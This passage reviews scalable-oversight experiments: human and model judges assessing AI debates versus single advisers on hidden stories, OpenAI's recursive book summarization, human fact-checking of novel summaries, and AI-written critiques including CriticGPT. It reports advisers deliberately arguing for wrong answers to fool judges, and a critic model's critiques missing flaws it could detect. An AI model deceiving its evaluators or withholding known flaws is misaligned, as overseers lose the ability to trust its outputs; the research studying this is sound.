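Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, or around four minutes of reading, though the researchers did not report how long readers spent. They describe debates as 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the average number of rounds (2.7 in debates and 4.0 in consultancies). But two debaters together wrote more per round than one adviser, so by the published averages debates contained only about 11% less argument.

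#### Confidence and its cost

The scoring rule rewarded readers for honest probabilities. A reader's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A reader who said 50-50 and stopped immediately would score −1, while one who put 99% on the wrong answer would score about −6.6.

The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. Readers in consultancies picked the right answer three times out of four, but their confident mistakes lowered their scores so much that they would have done better by declaring themselves undecided at the start. Their final probabilities differed from their accuracy by an average of 17 points, compared with 11 points in debates. Readers in debates were also overconfident at the high end, where judgments made with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

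The researchers also used GPT-4 as a debater and as an adviser. Readers were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the sessions with the adviser, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was less convincing than people when it defended wrong answers. When it did so as an adviser, readers were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the adviser was a person.

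### Models argue and people judge

Khan and colleagues used newer models to produce better debates. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model released in late 2023, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. A single adviser could write up to 300 words per round, so both kinds of transcript were limited to 900 words.

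A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story's text exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation. The researchers told readers to trust only verified quotations.

They recruited 30 readers and kept the 21 whose judgments agreed most with the others' and whose explanations were best. In the main test, these readers made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Another 480 judgments, on 24 other questions, show how well people did without a transcript.

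| What the judge had | Human readers | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Transcript with one adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Transcript of a debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full story | Not tested | 92.5% |

Even without a transcript, people scored above the 50% expected from guessing. The wording of the answers may have given some of them away, or the 24 questions may have been unusually easy to guess, but the experiment can't show which. Debate would have kept 97% of full-story readers' gain over guessing if those readers had scored 89%, the lower bound the researchers suggest, and 76% if they had scored 100%.

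Half of the human set-ups were interactive, and readers commented after each round. In the other half, readers saw a finished transcript, and in consultancies a model had asked the questions for them. Accuracy in debates was the same in both.

Readers of debates were more often right than their stated confidence suggested. In the non-interactive debates, 65% of judgments were made with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Combining several readers' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But six people reading a 900-word transcript spend about 23 minutes in total, roughly as long as one person needs to read the story. Pooling votes therefore makes much more sense when nobody can read the original.

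The researchers report more than a thousand hours of work for 6,476 judgments across all stages of the project, an average of at least nine minutes each. An average reader needs about four minutes to read 900 words, so people probably also spent time weighing the arguments or waiting for replies.

### What a verified quotation guarantees

A genuine quotation can support a false answer, as in the 2022 debate about the alien ship. Readers in that study could check the story, but readers who cannot see the text depend on the opposing debater to point out what a quotation leaves out.

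Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that readers had judged wrongly and found that in 67% of them the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly, often leaving out a line from the story that would have settled the matter. In 26% of these debates, the right answer was hard to prove with quotations. As in 2023, the most common problem in consultancies was that readers failed to extract the key evidence from an adviser who was hiding it.

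Quotations seem to have mattered more than arguments. Of 16 readers surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers also tested this directly, but only with a model as judge. The model did best with quotations alone, worse with arguments and quotations, and worst with arguments alone. Arguments in ordinary language helped the side with the wrong answer. In the 2022 studies, human readers likewise did at least as well with snippets alone as with snippets and arguments. Nobody has run the same comparison with people who cannot see the story.

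### Why debate helped after failing to help in 2022

The studies differ in many ways at once:

| | The two 2022 studies | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Open to skimming | Hidden | Hidden |
| Time limit | 90 seconds or five minutes | None | None reported |
| Rounds | One, or one with a reply | As many as the reader wanted | Three |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters | GPT-4-Turbo |
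| Compared with | Passage, with or without snippets | One adviser | One adviser, or no transcript |

Readers in the 2022 studies could skim the whole passage, although *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) implies that they saw only short quotations. Michael and colleagues suspect that being able to skim made the arguments less useful. The scores without arguments fit this explanation. People who skimmed for 90 seconds were right 65% to 69% of the time, while people with no access to the story started near 50% or 60%.

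This explanation is still a conjecture, because no study has hidden the text from some human readers and shown it to others. It also explains only part of the difference. Readers in 2023 and 2024 who never saw the story were right more often than the 2022 readers who had the passage, snippets and arguments together, and hiding a text cannot by itself make people more accurate. Some of the difference probably comes from the questions, since both later studies kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

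**Rounds and questions from the reader.** Letting readers question the debaters probably made little difference, because human readers in the 2024 experiment did equally well without it. The number of rounds has been tested directly only with model judges, which were most accurate after one or two rounds and did no better with more. Human readers reached 88% accuracy after three fixed rounds, so debates evidently don't need to be open-ended to work.

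In a 2023 study, 25% of the debates that readers judged wrongly had ended after a single round, which may point the other way. But the researchers do not report how many correctly judged debates ended that early, so it is unclear whether stopping early caused the mistakes.

**Skill.** Researchers have tested the effect of skill more thoroughly than the other explanations. With a model as judge, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments, while more persuasive advisers led to less accurate ones. Skill helps a debater more when defending the truth, because better quotations are available, but when a skilled adviser argues for a wrong answer, nobody is there to expose the deception. Human readers were also less accurate when weaker models debated, though on different questions. In 2023, replacing GPT-4 with humans raised accuracy in debates from 78%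 to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%, but neither change was statistically significant.

The 2022 writers were not necessarily too unskilled. Nobody has compared them with the later debaters on the same questions, and the researchers who rated their arguments thought the arguments were fairly good.

No study has varied the time limit for people reading a debate about a hidden text. Parrish and colleagues allowed five minutes, which is enough to read a 900-word transcript, but readers in 2024 apparently took nine minutes or more, so extra time might have helped.

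Comparing debate with a single adviser who is wrong half the time is harsh on the adviser. In 2023, dishonest human advisers fooled readers in 40% of their consultancies. If half of the advisers were honest, readers must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones. If advisers were instead right nine times out of ten and readers behaved the same way, readers would be right about 85% of the time, as often as in debates. Readers who simply believed the adviser would be right 90% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when people have good reason to doubt the adviser.

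The comparison also combines the effect of seeing arguments for both answers with the effect of letting debaters rebut each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, mentions a harder comparison from 2024 called double consultancy, which resembles showing someone the arguments for both sides. It was the strongest baseline tested in the work that introduced it. Neither experiment on hidden stories with human readers included it, so we don't know how much of the 10-point advantage comes from rebuttal.

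### Debates without a hidden text, 2025 and 2026

Michael and colleagues warned that they had not tested debate on people who already held strong beliefs. Two later experiments studied the effect of prior beliefs, using claims about the real world. In both, people judged a claim, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then judged the claim again. Neither experiment gave debaters a story or report to quote that the judges could not read, so the two extend the earlier work to new subjects but do not replicate it.

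*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19 and recruited both sceptics and people with mainstream views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) used 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. It had 507 participants across five conditions. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the arguments. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate took about two and a half minutes to read. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

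| Subject | Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (2025) | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19 (2025) | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Science and technology (2026) | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology (2026) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

People were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser, by about 10 points in the first experiment and about 9 in the second, close to the 10-point gaps found in 2023 and 2024. But their accuracy was much lower than the 84% and 88% reached by readers who judged debates about stories. Much of this difference may be because debaters in the story experiments could prove what the text said, but the questions and readers' prior beliefs also differed.

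In the COVID-19 experiment, a single adviser reduced accuracy most among people with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with a debate. Advisers also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

The 2026 gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the group happened to start well below chance. If the debate had merely confused people into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of about ten points either way, so this result alone is not enough to conclude that people did better than guessing. In another condition, people read the same kind of debate before discussing it in groups, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. That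 gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a modest real effect plausible.

High confidence was also a less reliable sign of accuracy than in the story debates. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time and made up only 28% of the total.

Newer models are not reliable judges either. In the 2026 experiment, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Unlike the human participants, these models already knew most of the answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* had concluded from 2024 experiments that, when no information was hidden, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak model directly. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but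 Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Elasky and others found in 2026 that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

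## Rating summaries of whole novels without reading them: OpenAI's 2021 study

In the debate experiments, readers judged one question about a story of about 5,000 words. A novel is roughly twenty times as long, and anyone rating a summary of it has to judge the whole plot at once. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried to get useful ratings from people who had not read the book in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They had a language model summarize a book in small pieces and then summarize the summaries, and asked people to check one step at a time.

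The OpenAI researchers meant the project as a test of scalable oversight. In the 2021 announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback*, three of them propose that models help the people who evaluate them.

### From a whole book to one page

A program cut each book into about 200 sections of roughly 600 tokens (word pieces), or about 450 words each. A version of GPT-3 summarized each section in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model condensed each group into one summary. The program and model repeated these steps until a single summary remained, usually after three rounds of merging.

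| Step | Number of summaries | What the model read for each | Longest allowed summary | All summaries together, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of the book | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | 25,600 tokens |
| First merge | About 20 | 10 to 13 summaries | 192 tokens | 3,840 tokens |
| Second merge | About 3 | Up to 8 summaries | 384 tokens | 1,150 tokens |
| Final merge | 1 | The summaries from the second merge | 384 tokens | 384 tokens |

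The last column and the number of second merges are calculated from the researchers' other figures. Two hundred sections of 600 tokens make 120,000 tokens, so the final summary is at most 1/300 as long as the book. It has at most about 290 words, and most summaries were well below that limit. The shortest summaries in LCFO, the dataset with summaries of three lengths, were 5% as long as the original, about fifteen times that proportion.

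The sections were so small because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A section from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the program also gave the model as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. For example, when the model summarized pages 5 and 6, its input also included the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4.

### What the readers checked, and how long it took

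Readers wrote summaries for the model to imitate, and they also chose the better summary from pairs the model had written. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward when they trained the first model further.

Readers judged a summary only against the text the model had been given for that step. At the lowest level this was a passage from the book, but at every higher level it was a set of the model's own summaries, which readers had to take as true. A summary that repeated a mistake from the level below therefore counted as accurate.

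The researchers took more care over length than Wang and colleagues did when comparing long and short paper summaries. They told readers to imagine each summary had a word budget equal to its length, and to choose the one that used its budget better. They report that length had an insignificant effect on ratings under this instruction.

The time savings were large. Reading a whole book took a person over 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took over an hour more. If the books were about as long as the training books, which averaged over 100,000 words, these people read at about 140 words a minute, well below Brysbaert's average of 238. People probably read more slowly and reread more when they know they must write a summary.

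For a single section, readers needed about 2.5 minutes to read the text, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. They usually made three comparisons per section, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison, including the reading. Wu and colleagues estimate that reading and summarizing a whole book takes over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. In the time it took to collect 100,000 summaries and comparisons, people could have read and summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

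The method saves time in training because readers check a few steps from each of many books and the model generalizes from them. It does not save time when checking a particular book. Reading all 200 sections and comparing two summaries of each, at 4 minutes per section, would take more than 13 hours, as long as reading the book and summarizing it. Someone checking one final summary can review the last merge in a few minutes, but then has to trust all the earlier summaries it was built from.

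### What people who had read the books thought

Wu and colleagues tested the method on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a book review site. Of these, 34 were fiction and six non-fiction, and the model had seen none of them in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. When comparing two model summaries of the same book, they agreed on which was better nearly 80% of the time, against 50% by chance.

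Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average for human-written summaries, and over 15% received a 5. The researchers generated three summaries per book, 120 in all, so about six received a 6 and roughly four in five must have scored 4 or lower. On average, people wrote much better summaries than the model.

The model's summaries of the six non-fiction books received surprisingly high ratings, given that the researchers had trained it mainly on fiction. Those books ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th of the 40 by average summary rating. Hurried readers in QuALITY also did better with non-fiction than with stories.

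People who had read the books rated the final summaries significantly lower than readers rated the model's work at any individual step. A supervisor who looked only at the step ratings would have overestimated how well the model summarized books. It is unclear by how much, because the researchers did not have both kinds of reader rate the same final summaries. Some of the gap may be because a 450-word passage is easier to summarize than a novel.

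### How mistakes reached the final summary

The researchers' main explanation is that errors accumulate. Each merge can introduce new mistakes and passes on most of the old ones, because the model no longer has access to the book.

For example, in one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A reader checking this summary against the same passage could easily approve it. At the next level, a reader would see a proposal in the input and mark down a summary that left out such an important event.

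Readers named confusion between characters as the most frequent and serious problem in the summaries. In *In an Instant*, a 2020 novel by Suzanne Redfearn, the narrator, Finn, dies in a road accident and watches over her family and her best friend Mo as a ghost. In the model's final summary, the crash kills Mo, who then appears at a wedding a few paragraphs later. People who had read the book gave this summary 2 out of 7 overall and 1.5 for accuracy. Someone who had not read the book might have noticed the contradiction but could not have told which statement was wrong.

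The step-by-step method also loses information, even when every statement in the summary is true. The model may leave out a clue in a detective story because it looks trivial in its own section, and no later merge can recover it. A slowly growing resentment may never be prominent enough in any one chapter to be mentioned, even if it is what the novel is about.

One summary of Barack Obama's memoir, *A Promised Land*, left out that he had been president. Another summary of the book, by the same kind of model, opened with his election victory. Summaries of the same book differed partly because the program randomly varied where it cut the text into sections. Readers would probably notice that the presidency was missing because they already know Obama held the office, but they have no such knowledge about an invented character.

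#### Poor inputs and reader agreement

Readers agreed less often about which new summary was better when the summaries they had to treat as the source were less coherent. Wu and colleagues suggest this is one reason feedback on the higher levels helped so little. A model trained only on the first part of each book, which covered a single merge and the sections below it, summarized full books about as well as a model trained on every level. The researchers could not determine the cause and did not rule out a bug in their training code.

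When agreement falls, researchers can at least tell that their ratings have become unreliable. The false marriage proposal would not lower agreement, because the sentence is clear and every reader with the same input would accept it. Since readers could agree perfectly and all be wrong, high agreement among people who see only condensed material is weak evidence that they are right about the original.

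The researchers had considered a design that might have caught more of these errors. Readers would have judged each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as a guide and checking the original text when something looked contradictory or confusing. The researchers kept the simpler design because their models could not take in enough text and because the task would have been harder for readers. Even the other design depends on readers suspecting a problem, and they would have little reason to question a marriage proposal in a summary of a Jane Austen novel.

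### Questions that a book summary can answer

Wu and colleagues also tested their summaries on NarrativeQA, the question set about books and film scripts. Its questions come from Wikipedia plot summaries, so they concern events that somebody thought worth summarising. This should favour a general summary.

The researchers themselves judged whether the final summaries contained the answers to 100 questions. They then reran the whole procedure with the question added at every step, telling the model to answer it from the text or, if it found no answer, to summarize the relevant information.

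| Kind of summary | Fully answerable | Partly answerable, or answer can be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| General | 10 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Written with the question in view | 29 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

The difference between 10 and 29 is too large to put down to chance. It is consistent with the SUMMAC result that summaries chosen to fit the analyst's topic worked better than the first tenth of an article. A general summary of a book has to leave out nearly everything, and its writer cannot know which detail someone will ask about. But writing a summary for each question takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process the entire book again every time.

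Both figures are probably too low, since the researchers found that many texts in NarrativeQA seemed to be the wrong ones for their questions. The figures also come from the system's builders judging whether an answer was present, not from hurried readers trying to find it.

Longer summaries helped too. A separate question-answering model scored 21.0 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers when it worked from the set of summaries one level below the final one, against 18.5 with the final summary alone. The researchers also tried GPT-3 as the question-answerer. Without seeing any summary, it beat the best earlier results on all but one of the measures, where it came very close, presumably because it remembered many of the books. Its answers would therefore reveal little about the summaries.

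### Judging a summary without the book

Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, applied the same method to newer models, using only instructions where Wu and colleagues had needed special training. GPT-4 summarized 100 books published within the past year. It produced one set of summaries by repeated merging and another by going through each book from start to finish, updating a single running summary.

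Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries without having the books. They marked every confusing passage and wrote a question about each, which took about half an hour per summary. They marked 353 passages in the merged summaries and 840 in the running ones. Most of the problems were omissions, such as a mysterious man whom the summary never identified. The proofreaders agreed with 79.7% of the colleagues' marks they reviewed.

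Readers who haven't read a novel can catch contradictions in its summary. In one summary, Proctor marries his brother Malcolm to Cynthia, and a proofreader who remembered that Cynthia was Proctor's mother asked how a mother and son could marry. But these readers cannot catch a mistake that fits the rest of the summary. Chang and colleagues studied only coherence because the books' length made checking facts too difficult.

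### Checking claims with people who had read the book

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) found an affordable way to check the facts. They hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure, and bought electronic copies of 26 of those books. Almost all were from 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have learned the plots in training. This precaution matters because when Wu and colleagues gave their model a copy of *Harry Potter* with changed names, it restored the name Voldemort.

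Five models summarized each book by merging, in about 600 tokens on average, and GPT-4 broke the summaries into 3,158 claims. Each reader judged every claim about their book as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations. Readers could search the text throughout, and at the end they commented on what the summary had left out.

| Model | Tokens of the book read at once, at most | Claims rated faithful | Claims rated unfaithful or partly supported | Summaries criticized for omissions |
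|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 8.8% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 20.5% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 19.7% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 24.3% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 28.7% | 65% |

All of these models date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones have replaced them. Even the best summaries averaged about two claims, out of 23, that readers did not fully accept. Only four or five of the 130 summaries had no such claim (Kim and colleagues give both numbers). The percentages are less exact than they look, because a second reader who checked 115 of the claims disagreed with the first on 9%, which is about the error rate in Claude 3 Opus's summaries.

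GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were no more accurate than GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 Turbo could take in most of the novels in one or two pieces and GPT-4 worked from fragments of 2,048 tokens. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that merging summaries of fragments is harmless. The two models that read long stretches also gave too much weight to the end of the book, whereas readers in 2021 had complained that OpenAI's model concentrated on the beginning.

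#### What it took to find the errors

Checking the five summaries of one book took a reader about 11 hours, not counting the time spent reading the book. That is more than two hours per summary and about five minutes per claim. The researchers paid $40 per summary. By comparison, a reader in OpenAI's 2021 study judged one step in a few minutes.

The checks took so long partly because most errors were small distortions of something that does happen in the book. One summary of Tess Gerritsen's *The Spy Coast* described Maggie's relationship with a doctor called Danny as a brief affair, but they are married to each other. Of the 205 unfaithful claims the researchers analysed, 37% were refuted by a direct statement in the book, while 50% could be rejected only by reasoning from several facts. The same laboratory collected deliberately tricky claims of this kind for *One Thousand and One Pairs*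 (2024), a test of language models. One example is the false claim that Martha marries an art broker despite her romantic ties with Patrick. She does marry the broker, but before she becomes involved with Patrick, so only the word "despite" is false.

Quotations were less useful than in the debates about short stories. Kim and colleagues found that the passages readers quoted often gave too little context for someone who had not read the book to judge the claim. Some passages used pronouns where the claim used names. Some claims concerned the whole book, and one reader reported knowing at once whether such a claim was true but struggling to find a line that proved it. These readers were documenting their own verdicts, though. Debaters, who choose quotations to convince someone who cannot see the text, might have found better ones.

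Language models had the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to find the unfaithful claims about seven of the books. Its F-score, the combination of precision and recall used in SUMMAC, was 0.26 with the readers' quotations and 0.39 with the entire book. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58 with the entire book, still too low to replace human readers.

Some researchers have avoided the reading time by asking the person who wrote the text. In *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), nine skilled writers judged summaries of 25 of their own unpublished stories, none longer than 9,900 tokens. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 read each story in one go and shortened it by a factor of only seven to eleven. Both models still misrepresented something in over half of their summaries, so repeated merging cannot be the only source of mistakes.

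People also miss some mistakes when they have the text and time to read it. *STORYSUMM* (2024) compares several ways of having people check summaries of short stories posted on Reddit. Its conclusion calls for methods of merging the errors that different procedures find, which suggests that no single procedure finds them all.

### When the model can read the whole book

Later work has tackled errors in the merging procedure. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) gave Llama 3.1 models relevant passages from the original again at each merge. On legal and narrative texts, this consistently worked better than merging summaries alone. Wu and colleagues had wanted to give human readers similar access to the book.

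Many models no longer need to merge summaries of a novel's sections. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, the two models in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), can take in a million tokens, enough for the half-million words of *The Count of Monte Cristo*. But people still need as long to read a novel as they did in 2021, and the researchers had the two models grade their own and each other's summaries. For *Attention Flows* (2026), nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 5,400 summaries of 150 novels, which the researchers compared with human-written summaries. For some of the 5,400, they gave the model only the title and author, to see how much it had memorized.

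*LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well software detects invented content in summaries of novels, used 16 specialists in Chinese language and literature, who worked through the texts one unit at a time without strict time limits. They had to identify the false sentences and explain what was wrong with them, and pairs who disagreed discussed the case until they agreed.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, focused on finding where a mistake began. Their software checks a claim from the final summary against the texts the model used to write that summary, then against the texts behind those, and so on down to the book. If the texts at one level support the claim but those further down don't, the mistake probably arose at the last level that supported it. Wu and colleagues had already pointed out that a person with all the intermediate summaries could trace a statement back this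 way.

Tracing shortens the search, since a reader only has to look at a few sentences per level, but it would not settle every case. For the false proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*, tracing would lead the reader to the same passage that misled the model, in which a man asks for the heroine's hand. The reader would have to read the rest of the chapter to learn that he was asking for a dance.

To test the software, Metropolitansky and Larson summarized 22 of the books from *FABLES* again and kept every intermediate summary. They extracted 734 claims from the final summaries and labeled each as supported by the book or not. Researchers could use this material to make the comparison missing from the 2021 study, by having readers judge the claims from the intermediate summaries alone and counting how many unsupported claims they accepted.

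## Finding flaws with the help of written critiques: OpenAI's 2022 study and its successors

A model with access to a book could point out mistakes that people cannot catch from the summary alone. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with shorter texts in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to write critiques of summaries, then counted the flaws that people found with and without the critiques. Readers could consult the full text throughout, so the experiment tests whether critiques direct people's attention well, not whether they help people judge a text they cannot see.

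### One summary and its critique

Each summary covered a single topic in a short story, Wikipedia article or web page. Contractors paid hourly by OpenAI wrote over 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 passages and answered them in a paragraph or less. They also listed flaws in summaries, judged whether other critiques were helpful, and rewrote summaries to fix the flaws. The researchers trained the models to imitate all this work.

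Saunders and colleagues illustrate the tasks with a story about a quiet king. The task is to summarize the story's setting. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom and then describes the king and the narrator. But the passage ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve", so the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. The one-sentence critique is that the answer should mention the video game, and the rewritten summary does.

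Someone who skimmed the start of the story would miss the clue, but could confirm it in seconds after reading the critique. The rewritten summary is still weak, because the question was about the setting and three of the summary's four sentences are about the king and the narrator. The critique was right about the first flaw but gave the reader no reason to look for this one.

### Eight critiques and no time limit

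Saunders and colleagues chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words) for the experiment. They had trained the models only on shorter passages, and they expected critiques to help people more with longer ones. An average reader needs 6 to 12 minutes to read a passage of this length.

Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, a contractor wrote an honest one, and the same contractor wrote a misleading one with a flaw that was meant to be serious but hard to spot. Six people worked on each question, two per summary, one with critiques to help and one without. None had seen the passage before. They had to list as many different flaws as they could while reading only as much of the passage as they needed.

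Readers who received help also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. They could copy a critique into their list with one click and edit it. The model had to produce critiques even for a perfect summary, so readers had to decide which to reject.

There was no time limit, but the researchers recorded the time. In an earlier trial they had also tried a shorter list:

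| Help | Minutes per summary | Flaws found per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four critiques | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight critiques | 6.26 | 1.31 |

With eight critiques, people found 77% more flaws in the same amount of time. In the main experiment, critiques did not noticeably change the time either, apart from about one extra minute for each extra flaw found. If people took about six minutes there too, many of them cannot have read the whole passage, since they also had to read the summary and write down its flaws.

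The table below gives the main results. Its last three rows cover the misleading summaries, for which the person who had planted the flaw checked what the others found.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which readers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws found per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
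| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Overall, readers found about 50% more flaws with critiques. Saunders and colleagues also describe the gain on planted flaws as 50%, but the share found rose from 27% to 45%, an increase of two thirds. Their margins of error suggest that they tested roughly 80 to 100 misleading summaries in each condition, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 percentage points. Even with eight critiques, readers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

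Readers with critiques reported more flaws, but the share of valid reports hardly changed, so they also made more invalid reports. By these figures, the number of invalid reports rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

*AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the study, describes the ease of the task as an important limitation, because people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Harder tasks leave more room for help but also make it more difficult to tell valid critiques from invalid ones.

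### Whether readers searched less for themselves

Readers with critiques took most of the flaws they reported from the model's list and edited only 15.3% of those. They took about as many from the list as unaided readers found in total. Since they reported about 50% more flaws overall, they must have found only about half as many on their own as unaided readers did.

People who copied flaws from the list did not necessarily search less. If the list already included the flaws they would have noticed, copying them was sensible. But they may also have stopped looking once they had gone through the list, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

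One published trial shows what the second possibility would look like. In the passage, the narrator finds a colleague, Mike, lying dead beside a golf cart. She runs to the cart, but the model's summary has her walking. An unaided reader noticed this and called it a major error. The reader with critiques rated the same summary 6 out of 7. That reader's one complaint, a minor one copied from the list of critiques, was that the summary contained unnecessary information. The model's helpfulness score for that critique was only 0.16 out of 1. Two different people did these trials, so one may simply have read more carefully.

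Relying on the list is riskier if the model leaves out flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by comparing two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. In one, the model directly estimated whether each summary had a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each summary, and people judged how serious the critiques were. The direct estimates led to better choices, and the gap did not shrink as the models grew. People who read only the critiques would therefore miss some of what the model could detect.

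The researchers also attached quotations to the critiques, with buttons that took the reader to the right place in the passage. The quotations saved a little under a minute but did not help people find more flaws. Highlighting the longest run of words that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time. In the New York University debate studies, quotations improved accuracy, but those readers had only 90 seconds and had to choose an answer.

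### Finding a flaw is not the same as judging correctly

A person can find a real flaw and still misjudge the summary as a whole. One question asked what happened to a girl called Yafa in the winter of 1990. Israeli soldiers came for her father, but in the misleading summary they came for her mother. The reader who had critiques copied the correction from them, marked the error as critical and then gave the summary 7 out of 7, the score for a perfect answer. An unaided reader found the same error and gave the summary 5.

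In another trial, the misleading summary claimed that a ministry in Azerbaijan works to prevent crimes by judges, where the honest summary referred to the police service. The reader with critiques found the error, while the unaided reader complained only about omissions. Both rated the summary 5 out of 7, so the ratings alone would not have shown that the critiques helped.

The Yafa rating was probably a slip, but the main results have the same problem. Critiques lowered the average rating of model summaries from 5.6 to 4.9. This is an improvement only if the summaries deserved the lower rating, and the study had no gold ratings to check this against. When two contractors ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared the summaries themselves.

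Saunders and colleagues had first tried to measure judgments directly by asking people to choose the better of two summaries. They treated the combined choices of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques made the comparisons faster, and critiques written by people also improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The model's critiques produced only a small gain that could have been due to chance, and the researchers stopped because a clear result would have needed far more work.

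That gold answer was also unfair to critiques, because a reader who noticed a flaw with a critique's help would be marked wrong if most unaided people missed it. A better test needs material whose errors experts have already identified. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions with marked errors, so a researcher can check separately whether a judge reached the right verdict and whether the judge found the true error. Recchia and colleagues argue that the two are different. Someone who rejects a flawed solution because of an imaginary mistake has reached the right verdict by luck. If half of the solutions in a test are flawed, a person who rejects all of them gets half of the verdicts right without finding any errors.

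### Critiques of computer code

OpenAI later moved on to a harder task, reviewing code that ChatGPT had written. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT from the same family of models as GPT-4. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so that the errors would be known. They also tested CriticGPT on bugs that contractors had caught earlier in ChatGPT's normal output.

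The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code. They took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. Some worked alone, while others started from a CriticGPT draft that they could cut, edit or extend. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who had written them.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than reviewers working alone. On bugs that contractors had caught earlier, raters preferred its critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. They preferred critiques by reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft 60% of the time, so adding a person did not make raters prefer the critiques more often.

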